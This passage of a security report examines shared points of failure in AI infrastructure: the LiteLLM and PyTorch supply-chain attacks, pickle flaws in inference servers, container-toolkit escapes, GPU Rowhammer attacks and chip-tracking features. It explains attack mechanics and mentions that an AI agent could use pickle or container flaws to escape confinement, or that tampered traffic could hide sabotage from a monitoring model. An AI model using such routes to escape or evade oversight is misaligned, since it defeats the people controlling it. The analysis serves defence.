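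The attackers did not change PyTorch itself, but an attack in 2022 came closer. Between 25 and 30 December that year, people who installed PyTorch's nightly builds (experimental versions released daily) on Linux could receive a malicious package called torchtriton. PyTorch kept a genuine package of that name, containing the Triton kernel language, on its own server. An attacker uploaded another to PyPI under the same name, and the installer gave PyPI's copy priority, so the attacker needed no stolen publishing rights. The malware copied private files such as login keys, but it did not affect PyTorch's stable releases, which a developer would normally choose for a large training run.

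LiteLLM, Lightning, Sonatype and SOCRadar did not name any frontier training run that the malware reached in their accounts of the 2026 attacks. This is weak evidence, because a laboratory has little reason to announce that its run was affected, but there are other reasons to think the attacks did not interfere with one. A run already under way, with its software versions fixed, would not have picked up a release that was online for an hour. Many developers of the largest models use Megatron-LM or their own code instead of Lightning. The malware stole credentials and did not alter gradients or weights.

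Stolen credentials could still give an attacker access to a model's weights, because an engineer's laptop or a build machine may hold a key to the storage where a laboratory keeps them. The attacker would not need access to the training run. SOCRadar's list of exposed organisations shows 3,459 secrets for X Corp, which belongs to the same group as Grok's developer. These secrets seem to come from only six files.

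The list also includes several suppliers of the shared stack, among them Nvidia with 153 secrets, Amazon Web Services with 19 and Samsung with 10. A credential for publishing CUDA software would be far more useful to an attacker than one for LiteLLM, because it could give access to most frontier developers at a much lower layer of the stack. The counts do not show whether the thieves had such a credential, and SOCRadar reports no sign that anybody used Nvidia's secrets.

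In May, another wave of attacks poisoned more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, according to LiteLLM's incident reports (LiteLLM, 2026). One of the PyPI packages was the library that Mistral, a leading AI developer, publishes for calling its models. LiteLLM also offers access to Mistral's models, but it was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the package. Mistral's library, like LiteLLM, helps people use finished models and is not used to train them.

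### LiteLLM again in October

To close the route the attackers had used in March, Dholakia and Jaff promised that LiteLLM would separate the environments for tests, scans and releases, use publishing credentials that expire quickly, and sign its releases. A digital signature lets users check that a file came from the project and hasn't been changed since. Signing would have exposed the poisoned March versions to anyone who checked, because the attackers bypassed the official release process.

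Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the second attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. The team soon removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool, an experimental system that let AI agents propose changes to code. To do this, the tool held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave full rights over every project in it. The attacker used this token to steal two engineers' tokens.

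The attacker also got past the other protections on the release process. They first tried to point the process at a malicious copy of LiteLLM through an ordinary proposal, which failed because too few people had the right to approve it. They then used the owner's token to switch that restriction off. Publishing a release also normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week to get bug fixes out faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. With several stolen tokens, the attacker could act as both engineers. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

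LiteLLM 1.107.0 went online at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, with a valid signature. PyPI's copy stayed available until 13:23. The official container images (ready-to-run bundles of the gateway and everything it needs) stayed up until 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Users of the official image had been safe in March, but this time anyone who downloaded the image labelled "latest" or "main-stable" also got the malware, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*.

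Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October release. The March versions had reached almost as many in less than half the time. More users may have locked LiteLLM to a specific version since then, but the difference could also come from the time of day or a fall in LiteLLM's popularity. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon logins gave access to. Wiz compares this to earlier cases in which criminals ran AI services at their victims' expense. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP over the earlier campaign, but LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

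An attacker who controlled a gateway could gain more than free computing. Suppose a company uses Claude to write code and GPT to check it for sabotage, and sends both models' traffic through LiteLLM. The two models come from different developers and run on different chips, but the attacker could remove suspicious lines before the code reached GPT. The October malware installed a backdoor on infected machines, so this may have been possible, although the attacker seems to have been after credentials.

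A gateway can also fail for all its users by accident, but such accidents have usually required particular conditions. In September, a bug in version 1.100.0 repeatedly crashed one customer's gateways, but only because a model provider kept failing while a database was unreachable. By contrast, the malware's maker designed it to run on every machine that installed it.

### Where the defences failed

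Both attacks on LiteLLM began with a credential that its owner knew had leaked. Aqua did not fully replace its credentials, and LiteLLM never cancelled the master key. Cancelling the leaked credentials promptly would probably have stopped both attacks before there was a malicious release, and would have taken almost no work compared with what thousands of companies later had to do to replace their own credentials.

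Signatures protect against forged releases, but not against malicious releases that an intruder produces through the real release process. Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without storing a permanent key, so there is no key to steal. This would not have stopped the October attack, because LiteLLM's own system would have signed the malware.

PyPI quarantined the poisoned releases quickly in both cases, but too late for many users, because stolen credentials keep working until someone revokes them. The malware also kept running on machines that already had it after PyPI blocked the March versions. The last stolen data in SOCRadar's records dates from almost nine hours after the block.

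Pinning, which means telling the installer to use one exact version, protected people. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected in March because it pinned its packages. But whoever controls a project may be able to point an existing version label at different code. When TeamPCP took over Trivy, it redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's add-on for automated builds to malicious code, so builds pinned to an old version got the malware too. A stronger pin records a hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. The hashes also have to cover the packages that each package depends on, or malware can enter through those.

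Dholakia and Jaff also proposed waiting before installing any new version. A company that waited one day would have avoided all three malicious LiteLLM versions. Waiting works partly because other people install immediately and run into the problem first, and in March they noticed only because the malware had a bug. If everyone waited, discovery would depend on automated scanners and on researchers who inspect new packages. Waiting also leaves a developer exposed for longer when the new version fixes a security flaw.

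## A security flaw copied across inference servers

The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM first had to break into the project, but an accidental programming mistake can also let strangers run code on a company's machines. In November 2025 the security company Oligo Security described one such mistake in six products that run AI models, and called the pattern ShadowMQ. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the startup Modular made four of them. The other two, vLLM and SGLang, are open-source projects.

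### How loading data can run a program

A server for a large model consists of several programs, often on several machines, that send each other requests and results. The programs hold this data in memory as Python objects, such as lists and tables, so the sender has to turn each object into a string of bytes and the receiver has to turn the bytes back into an object. Python's built-in tool for both steps is pickle.

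A format such as JSON contains only data, but a pickle contains a small program for rebuilding an object, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Python runs that program when it loads the pickle, and the program can call almost any function on the machine, including functions that copy files or start other software. Inspecting the object afterwards offers no protection because the program has already run.

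Pickle is fine for messages between programs that trust each other, but the six products received pickles over network connections that did not authenticate the sender. Anyone who could reach such a connection could run code on the server. The connections used ZeroMQ, a popular messaging library. Its Python version, pyzmq, has a function called recv_pyobj that receives a message and immediately unpickles it, so a programmer could create the flaw in one line without mentioning pickle.

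### Six products and their fixes

The researchers first found the flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications with its Llama models. They told Meta on 29 September 2024, according to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*, and Meta released a fix 11 days later. The maintainer of pyzmq agreed that recv_pyobj was unsafe with untrusted senders, but said that Meta had chosen to use it on an open connection. The library's documentation now warns against this. The warning doesn't fix programs that already use the function, and the researchers later found the same pattern in five more products.

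The table shows how each maker responded, according to Oligo Security. The date for TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's inference software, comes instead from the company's *Security Bulletin* (2025).

| Product | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with JSON | 10 October 2024 |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | Required each message to carry a code that only a sender with a secret key can produce | 29 April 2025 |
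| vLLM | Left the flaw in its old engine, which was already off by default | May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data-only format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | By November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | No fix | As of November 2025 |

vLLM's maintainers said they had decided not to fix its flaw, although Oligo Security counts it as fixed. According to *CVE-2025-30165* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, they decided this because a fix would have required large changes to an engine they were already replacing, and because the flaw affected only models split across several machines in a particular way. They advised anyone still using that arrangement to keep it on a secure network.

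The fixes also differ in strength. Meta and Modular switched to formats that can't carry instructions, which removes the danger no matter who sends the message. Nvidia's check blocks senders who lack the secret key, but an intruder who obtained the key could presumably still send a harmful pickle.

### Copied code and repeated mistakes

SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Researchers found the flaw in Llama Stack first, and The Hacker News (2025) calls it the root cause of the others, but Oligo Security documents no copying from Meta to vLLM or Nvidia. Their programmers may have chosen the same convenient method independently, like Knight and Leveson's students. Coding assistants make such coincidences more likely because they tend to repeat common examples, safe or not.

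A company that kept SGLang as a backup for vLLM could therefore have had the same flaw in both products. An attacker would have needed to find the right connection on each, but the same kind of message would have worked on both. For this flaw, the six products were closer to one option than to six separate ones.

Products that share less code can have different flaws. llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on one's own computers, uses C and C++ instead of Python. In November 2026 it turned out to have a serious flaw, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*. An attacker could make the program write to memory outside the area meant for a calculation. An attacker would have needed separate methods to take over llama.cpp and vLLM. Even so, the flaw was again in an optional component that spreads a model over several machines and accepted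 messages from unknown senders.

### More of the same flaw in 2026

vLLM's position has improved. vLLM (2025) first announced that it would leave the old engine alone, but its advisory now lists version 0.10.0 as patched. Add-ons can bring the problem back. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) describes unsafe loading of network messages in LMCache, an add-on for vLLM, in versions before 0.5.6. A company could have moved to vLLM's safe engine and still have been open to attack through LMCache. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) records unsafe loading in yet another inference server, LightLLM.

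In May 2026, Nvidia announced two more flaws of this type in TensorRT-LLM. One was in a function that receives updated weights during training. According to Corgea, a security company, Nvidia first restricted this function to objects from PyTorch, then narrowed the list to the few kinds it needed. TensorRT-LLM 1.2 fixes both flaws.

SGLang has had the most trouble. In February 2026 Igor Stepansky of Orca Security reported the same flaw in two more of its features, one for generating images and one for splitting work between machines. Stepansky also counted more than 20 uses of pickle across SGLang's code. The maintainers had not answered when Stepansky published in March, although the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that handles such reports, had also tried to reach them and had written a patch.

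Version 0.5.10 fixed those flaws, according to CERT/CC. Contributor zwang86 had written a restricted loader for SGLang, and a reviewer asked for figures on how much it would slow the server. In May, security researchers at Antiproof published three more flaws, two of them involving pickle. They too had received no reply. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described a flaw in a backup feature for models made of many specialised sub-networks. SGLang had begun moving to msgpack by then, but it still used pickle by default and had no patch for the new flaw.

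### Who was exposed

Oligo Security scanned the internet and found thousands of open ZeroMQ connections, some clearly belonging to working inference servers. Many unrelated programs also use ZeroMQ, so the total is not a count of vulnerable servers.

Most users of the six products were probably not open to attack from the internet. Modular's flaw mattered only if the user had switched on an experimental option, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-60455*. An attacker needed local access to the server to exploit the first TensorRT-LLM flaw, according to Nvidia's record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025). In vLLM, the vulnerable machines connected out to a main machine and loaded whatever it sent them, so an attacker had to take over that machine or redirect its traffic. The flaws Orca Security found did not affect SGLang's default setup for text, and Orca knew of no attacks using them when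 it published.

Outsiders often rated the flaws much more severe than the makers did. Meta gave the Llama Stack flaw 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk gave it 9.3. Nvidia gave its two flaws from 2026 scores of 7.5 and 6.3, while the American database gave both 9.8. Much of the difference depends on who can reach the connection. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) explains that vLLM is designed to put speed first and relies on its users to keep traffic between machines on an isolated network. That isolation prevents strangers from sending anything, and without it the higher scores are about right.

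Frontier developers are more likely than most users to need the vulnerable options, because a model too large for one machine has to run on several. SGLang's documentation recommended one of these options for serving DeepSeek-R1. xAI appears on SGLang's list of adopters, along with Nvidia, AMD and the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The list does not show which features these companies used or whether outsiders could reach those features.

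For a well-run laboratory, the main danger is that these flaws would help an attacker who is already inside its network. An intruder with one engineer's stolen credentials might reach a single machine, then use a malicious pickle to take over the rest of the cluster and copy the model's weights. An AI agent that runs code on the same network could do the same if it were trying to escape its restrictions. Isolating the cluster from the internet would not stop either attack.

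### PyTorch's safe loading option

PyTorch's usual format for saving models also uses pickle, so loading a stranger's model can run code that the stranger put in the file. PyTorch therefore offers an option called weights_only, which restricts the kinds of object a file can create. PyTorch's documentation described loading with this option as safe.

In April 2025, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) disclosed a way around PyTorch's weights_only safeguard. The researcher Ji'an Zhou discovered the flaw, which is catalogued as CVE-2025-32434. PyTorch could still read an old file format that it had no safe way to load, and it loaded these files unsafely even if the user had chosen weights_only, as a contributor explains in Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), a bug report for the Linux distribution Fedora. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw by checking for the old format.

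*New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, April 2026) reported another weakness. A file can overstate the size of an array of numbers it contains. PyTorch set aside memory for the array's actual size but used the stated size in later operations, which could then read or overwrite memory beyond the array. Xiao and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake in OpenCV's image reader nine years earlier.

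This weakness was probably not new by April. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), a January advisory, credits Zhou with finding two defects in weights_only, one of which matches Cherny's description. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes both. Cherny had reported the problem in December, and the PyTorch security team closed the report as out of scope two days after the advisory appeared. If the defects are the same, anyone who had installed 2.10.0 already had the fix when Cherny's article came out.

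Both flaws could have given an attacker full control of the machine, but the second was harder to exploit because it corrupted memory, which may only crash the program. The first let the file run commands directly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no attacks using either flaw when it assessed them, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) and *CVE-2026-24747* (2026).

The flaw put users at risk if they loaded untrusted files on an older version of PyTorch. A frontier developer mostly loads weights that it saved itself, though its researchers may also download rivals' open models to study them. Organisations that test many open models for dangerous abilities were more exposed. Some users had chosen `weights_only` as a precaution, and the same flaw defeated it for all of them. The option is still worth using, since loading an untrusted file without it is far more dangerous.

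Cherny recommends Safetensors, a format that stores only a model's numerical weights. Safetensors would not have protected users from a simpler flaw in NeMo, Nvidia's framework for building and adapting language models. Some authors publish Python code alongside a model's weights, and loading software normally runs that code only if the user agrees. NeMo's import tools ran this code without the user's consent. Cherny reported the flaw in September 2025, and Nvidia disclosed it in February 2026.

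### Is shared code safer because one fix serves everyone?

Widely shared code has many reviewers. According to Red Hat, three separate parties reported another flaw in vLLM, and Zhou and Cherny both seem to have found the same defect in PyTorch. A laboratory that writes its own inference server has only its own staff and contractors to look for mistakes.

When someone finds a flaw in shared code, one repair can protect every user. In June 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) disclosed a flaw that let a malicious model run code in vLLM. Version 0.22.0 of vLLM fixed it. By 7 July, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523*, the software company Red Hat had issued updates for its own products that contain vLLM. Its customers did not have to find or repair the flaw themselves.

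ShadowMQ is weaker evidence against shared code than it first appears, because several of the projects had copied the flawed code instead of sharing it. If vLLM, SGLang and Modular had all imported the same messaging component, one correction to it would have reached all three, but each had its own copy and needed its own fix. Meta fixed Llama Stack in 11 days, while SGLang still had unpatched cases of the same mistake 21 months later.

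AI strengthens the case for shared code in one respect. Models can search code for flaws far more cheaply than people can, and a search of PyTorch or vLLM benefits thousands of companies. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. But a frontier laboratory can also have its own model search its private code, so it depends less on outside reviewers than it used to. Attackers can use similar models on open code, and they can compare the versions before and after a fix to work out what to attack.

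Fixing flaws can also take much longer than finding them. People had already found SGLang's flaws, and the delay came from maintainers who did not respond. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Many of those discoveries were recent, so the figure would have fallen later.

Users then have to install the fix. The Linux distribution Fedora 42 still lacked the fix for the first weights_only flaw eight months after the flaw became public. The second flaw was still unfixed in that release a week before Fedora stopped supporting it, according to Alexander B's *CVE-2026-24747 python-torch* (2026). Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch as vulnerable in two releases of Debian, another Linux distribution, and describes the flaw as minor. A contributor to the Fedora report disagreed because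 users had been told the option was safe.

These delays are probably weak evidence about frontier developers, which tend to install PyTorch directly and have staff to keep it current. But even they can miss a vulnerable copy, because companies often package TensorRT-LLM inside a larger software image, as Corgea points out. A team may therefore be running a version that its own list of packages doesn't include. Updating the list won't help until someone rebuilds the image.

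A single fix for everyone protects better against widespread outages than against theft of model weights. If most companies install it within days, that greatly reduces the risk of many services going down together. But a thief may need only one company that hasn't installed the fix, and the published fix shows where to find the flaw.

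## Security flaws and disputed control features in Nvidia's hardware and drivers

A company that distrusts SGLang can install another inference server, but anyone who uses Nvidia's GPUs also has to use Nvidia's driver and, in most clouds, the Nvidia software that connects programs to the driver. Governments have also taken an interest in this part of the stack. American legislators want exported AI chips to report their location, and in 2025 China's internet regulator suspected Nvidia of having built in capabilities that went well beyond location reporting.

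### How customers share a GPU machine

Cloud companies often put several customers on one machine. Each customer's programs run in a container, which shows them only their own part of the machine. All the containers share one operating system, so a flaw in any software with full rights over that system can let one customer reach the others. Virtual machines separate customers more strictly because each has its own operating system.

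A container has no access to a GPU by default, since the driver sits outside it. When a container starts, Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives it the driver's files and access to the GPU. To do that, the toolkit has to run outside the container with full administrator rights. A cloud company could write its own version, but would have to keep it compatible with every new Nvidia driver.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in this toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. One of the toolkit's setup steps ran with full rights but accepted settings from inside the customer's container. A malicious customer could use those settings to run any code on the host machine, then read, steal or alter the data and models of everyone else on it. Nvidia's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), lists much the same consequences. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

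Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia on 17 May 2025, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. Nvidia published its security bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published the details two days later. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, and companies that couldn't update at once could switch off the faulty step.

It is harder to say which clouds were exposed. Wiz said that all the major cloud providers have AI services that rely on the toolkit and that the flaw could have affected thousands of organisations, but it named no cloud that had been broken into this way. A provider that used the toolkit was in serious danger only if it let strangers run their own containers on shared machines with no stronger barrier between them. If each customer had a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escaped from a container would still have been inside their own virtual machine. Some providers had no such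 barrier. A few months earlier, Wiz's researchers had used similar flaws to reach customers' data at Replicate and DigitalOcean.

Wiz had found another flaw in the same toolkit in 2024, CVE-2024-0132, which also let a container take over the whole machine. The two flaws came from different programming mistakes, so fixing the 2024 flaw did not fix the later one. Nvidia's first fix for the 2024 flaw was incomplete, and it issued another in February 2025. Virtual machines reduce reliance on this toolkit but not on Nvidia, because Nvidia also supplies the software that divides one GPU between several virtual machines. Nvidia also disclosed flaws in that software in July 2025.

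Frontier developers mostly rent or own whole clusters, so they rarely share a machine with strangers. A malicious container image could still have put them at risk, since it carries the attack with it and works even on machines with no internet connection. The October release of LiteLLM put malware into the project's official images. If an attacker had added an exploit for this flaw to a similar image, the malware could have escaped its container on any GPU machine with an old version of the toolkit.

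Container flaws also matter to frontier developers because AI agents could exploit them. An agent that does machine-learning research may need to build its own containers and run them on GPUs. If its developer confines it only with containers, the agent could use a known flaw in the toolkit to escape its container on any machine that hasn't been updated. Wiz recommends always adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

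### GPUHammer and the flipped bit

Nvidia can release a new toolkit within weeks, but a weakness in a memory chip lasts as long as the chip does. A GPU's main memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. The charges leak, so the memory refreshes them row by row, many times a second. Reading one row slightly disturbs the charges in the rows beside it. A program that reads the same row thousands of times between refreshes can disturb a neighbouring row enough to change a 0 to a 1 or vice versa. Researchers have known about this attack, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Rules about which memory each program may access don't stop it, because the attacker's program never accesses the memory it changes.

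*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first such attack on a separate graphics card. The researchers, at the University of Toronto, attacked Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud providers also rent out. Its memory refreshes about every 23 milliseconds, and flipping a bit took at least 12,300 reads of one row within that time. As a defence, the memory also refreshes the neighbours of any row that a program reads suspiciously often. This defence seemed able to track only 16 rows at once, so the researchers read up to 24 in turn, and it missed some. They spent about 30 hours on each of four sections of memory and found eight bits they could flip.

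They then attacked image-recognition models running on the same GPU. The attacking program released a piece of memory that contained a weak bit, and the victim's software stored part of its model there. The attackers could not choose which weight landed on the weak bit, so they tried up to 50 positions for each model. In the worst case for ResNet50, a well-known image classifier, one flipped bit cut accuracy from 80 percent to 0.02 percent. The worst cases for the other four models were about as bad.

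A single bit can do this because of how computers store numbers. The weights were in a 16-bit format, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for the digits. The exponent sets the power of two that multiplies the digits, and its top bit is worth 16. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 therefore multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, far larger than the weights around it. Flips among the digit bits changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Many language models use a different 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits. Its top exponent bit is in the same position, and changing it from 0 to 1 would multiply a weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

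If a model gets nearly every answer wrong, its owner will soon notice and reload it, so the result resembles an outage. Subtler changes would be worse. In *PrisonBreak* (2025), Coalson, Woo and colleagues, including all three of the Toronto researchers, reported removing a language model's refusals with at most 25 well-chosen bit flips. Eight weak bits in places the attacker can't choose are far from enough to do that.

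Error-correcting memory (ECC) would have prevented the attack. It stores extra bits with each block of data so that it can repair one wrong bit per block and detect two. The A6000 has ECC, but it is off by default, and the researchers left it off in their tests. Turning it on used about 6.5 percent of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. Nvidia advised customers to turn it on.

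### The attacks of 2026

Three follow-up papers, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach (2026), showed that an attacker could go beyond ruining a model and take over the whole computer. All three used flipped bits to alter the GPU's page tables, which record the parts of memory that each program may use, so that an ordinary program could give itself access to everything. The IOMMU, a safeguard that limits how much of the computer's main memory a device can reach, was off for GDDRHammer and GeForge but on for GPUBreach. ECC still stopped all three attacks.

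A fourth paper, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack that also overcomes ECC. It exploits the fact that the memory's defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals. Earlier attacks spent much of their time reading decoy rows to divert that defence. The new attack reads the rows that cause bit flips up to 6.6 times as often. On four models of workstation GPU, it flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 for the first attack. With so many flips, some blocks contain two or three wrong bits at once, which is more than ECC can repair.

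With ECC on, two bit errors in a block crash the GPU, and the researchers could crash an A6000 this way about once an hour. Three bit errors can register as a single error, in which case ECC "repairs" the wrong bit and the GPU keeps running. The result is silent data corruption, which also happens by accident in faulty chips. The researchers used such errors to gain full control of a computer with ECC on, in an attack that took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to run. They rented the other three GPUs from a cloud provider that did not let customers switch ECC on.

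The table combines the results of the two Toronto papers.

| Nvidia GPU | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | GDDR6 | Bit flips |
| A10, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | None |
| A30 | HBM2 | None |
| A100 | HBM2e | None, though only with the weaker attack of 2025 |
| H100, H200, Blackwell data-centre GPUs | HBM3 or HBM3e | Not tested |

Nobody in these studies flipped a bit on the kind of GPU used to train frontier models, but the high-bandwidth memory on those GPUs is vulnerable in principle. Earlier laboratory tests flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 reads of a row, not many more than the A6000 needed. Newer high-bandwidth memory corrects errors inside the memory chip, which makes attacks harder to carry out and to study. Lin and colleagues expect that several flips in the same block would defeat this correction too.

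Replacing a vulnerable Nvidia GPU with another designer's accelerator may not remove the problem, because the weak GDDR6 memory came from Samsung and the other accelerator could contain the same part. An attacker would still have to work out how that accelerator arranges its memory, which took the Toronto group considerable effort for the Nvidia GPU.

### China's accusation over the H20

These flaws were accidents, but China's government suspected Nvidia of planting one on purpose. The H20 is a weaker data-centre GPU that Nvidia designed for China to stay within American export limits. In April 2025 the US government stopped its sale by requiring a licence. In May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to include location verification. In mid-July Nvidia said the US government had promised to grant licences, and prepared to resume selling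 the H20 in China.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20 and to submit supporting documents. The regulator cited the American calls for chip tracking and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also have no kill switches or spyware, and that no chip should have them. A social media account linked to Chinese state television repeated the accusation a few days later. The authorities also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, according to press reports that month.

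The regulator published no technical evidence. Its public case was about what some American legislators wanted future chips to do, which is weak evidence about a chip Nvidia had already designed. China also had a commercial reason to steer its companies towards Huawei. The strongest reason to believe Nvidia is that it would have lost customers in every country if a hidden kill switch had been discovered. But outsiders had no good way to check the denial, because much of the firmware is secret and testing cannot show that a chip has no hidden functions. The accusation was probably false, but Chinese officials could reasonably take it seriously because the US Congress was openly discussing a milder version of the same thing.

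### How a chip can show where it is

A location check can use the time that a message takes. A server in a known place sends the GPU a random number. The GPU signs the number with a secret key that belongs to that GPU alone and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds to arrive:

distance from the server ≤ 150 × t kilometres

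If a GPU's reply reaches a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the GPU must be less than 600 kilometres away. That rules out China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can make the GPU seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

Real networks are slower and less direct than this, so the estimates are rough. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but may not identify the data centre.

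The check also has two gaps that better accuracy wouldn't close. A smuggled GPU that stays offline never replies, so the authorities learn that it is missing but not where it went. A GPU can also be where it should be while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. New American rules from November 2026 address the second gap separately by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

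### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft bill would accept inspections of data centres, statements from companies, or location checks of the kind described above, and so does not require signals from the chip. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. There is no written record of this, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

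Foster's account is easy to believe, because Nvidia already had most of what it needed. Its Fleet Intelligence service lets data-centre owners monitor their GPUs' health and check them for tampering. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service can also estimate a GPU's location from data about the server and the delay in its messages.

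On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs, will have to use the service. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also appoint a head of compliance who answers to both chief executive Jensen Huang and the board. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no starting date. The service covers a little over 100,000 GPUs so far, probably no more than a few percent of the data-centre GPUs Nvidia has sold.

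Nvidia made these promises under pressure. Huang was about to testify to Congress about smuggling, and on 3 December he told senators that computers containing Nvidia chips do reach China illegally. The same day, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this Scott's first sign of support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so the bills needed only Scott's approval to join the package.

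On 5 December the Act was still not law. Both chambers have to pass the package, and the president has to sign it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may have no choice but to bargain. The Act's chances look good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If enacted, it would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips.

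### What governments could do with a common chip

Concentration in one company's hardware has an advantage for governments that want to limit dangerous AI. If the leading countries agreed to pause or cap the training of more powerful models, each would want proof that the others were complying. Training code is easy to hide, but a frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips. Since Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, a monitoring feature in its products alone could cover much of the computing that inspectors would need to track.

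Yonadav Shavit described how this might work in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a log of its training runs. Inspectors would later pick chips at random and ask the developer to show, by repeating parts of the training, which run had produced the recorded weights. If a forbidden run had used a tenth of a country's chips, a random sample of 44 would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁴⁴). But random sampling requires a complete list of the country's chips, which location checks could help verify.

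Features like these would also give attackers a single target, and the harm from a breach would depend on what the feature can do. Someone who broke into a location service could learn where data centres are or fake a report, which would be unwelcome but far from disastrous. A feature that let inspectors see a model's weights would create a new way to steal them. Showing inspectors only a fingerprint of the weights would avoid most of that risk.

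A shutdown feature would be the most dangerous. Researchers at the RAND research institute described one version in 2024, in which a chip works only for a limited time or number of operations and then needs a new digitally signed licence. A government could withhold licences from a developer that was training something dangerous. But a thief with the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who blocked the supply of licences could stop every chip that depended on them. A backup machine with the same feature would stop too, so every failure of the licensing system would be a shared failure in the beta-factor model.

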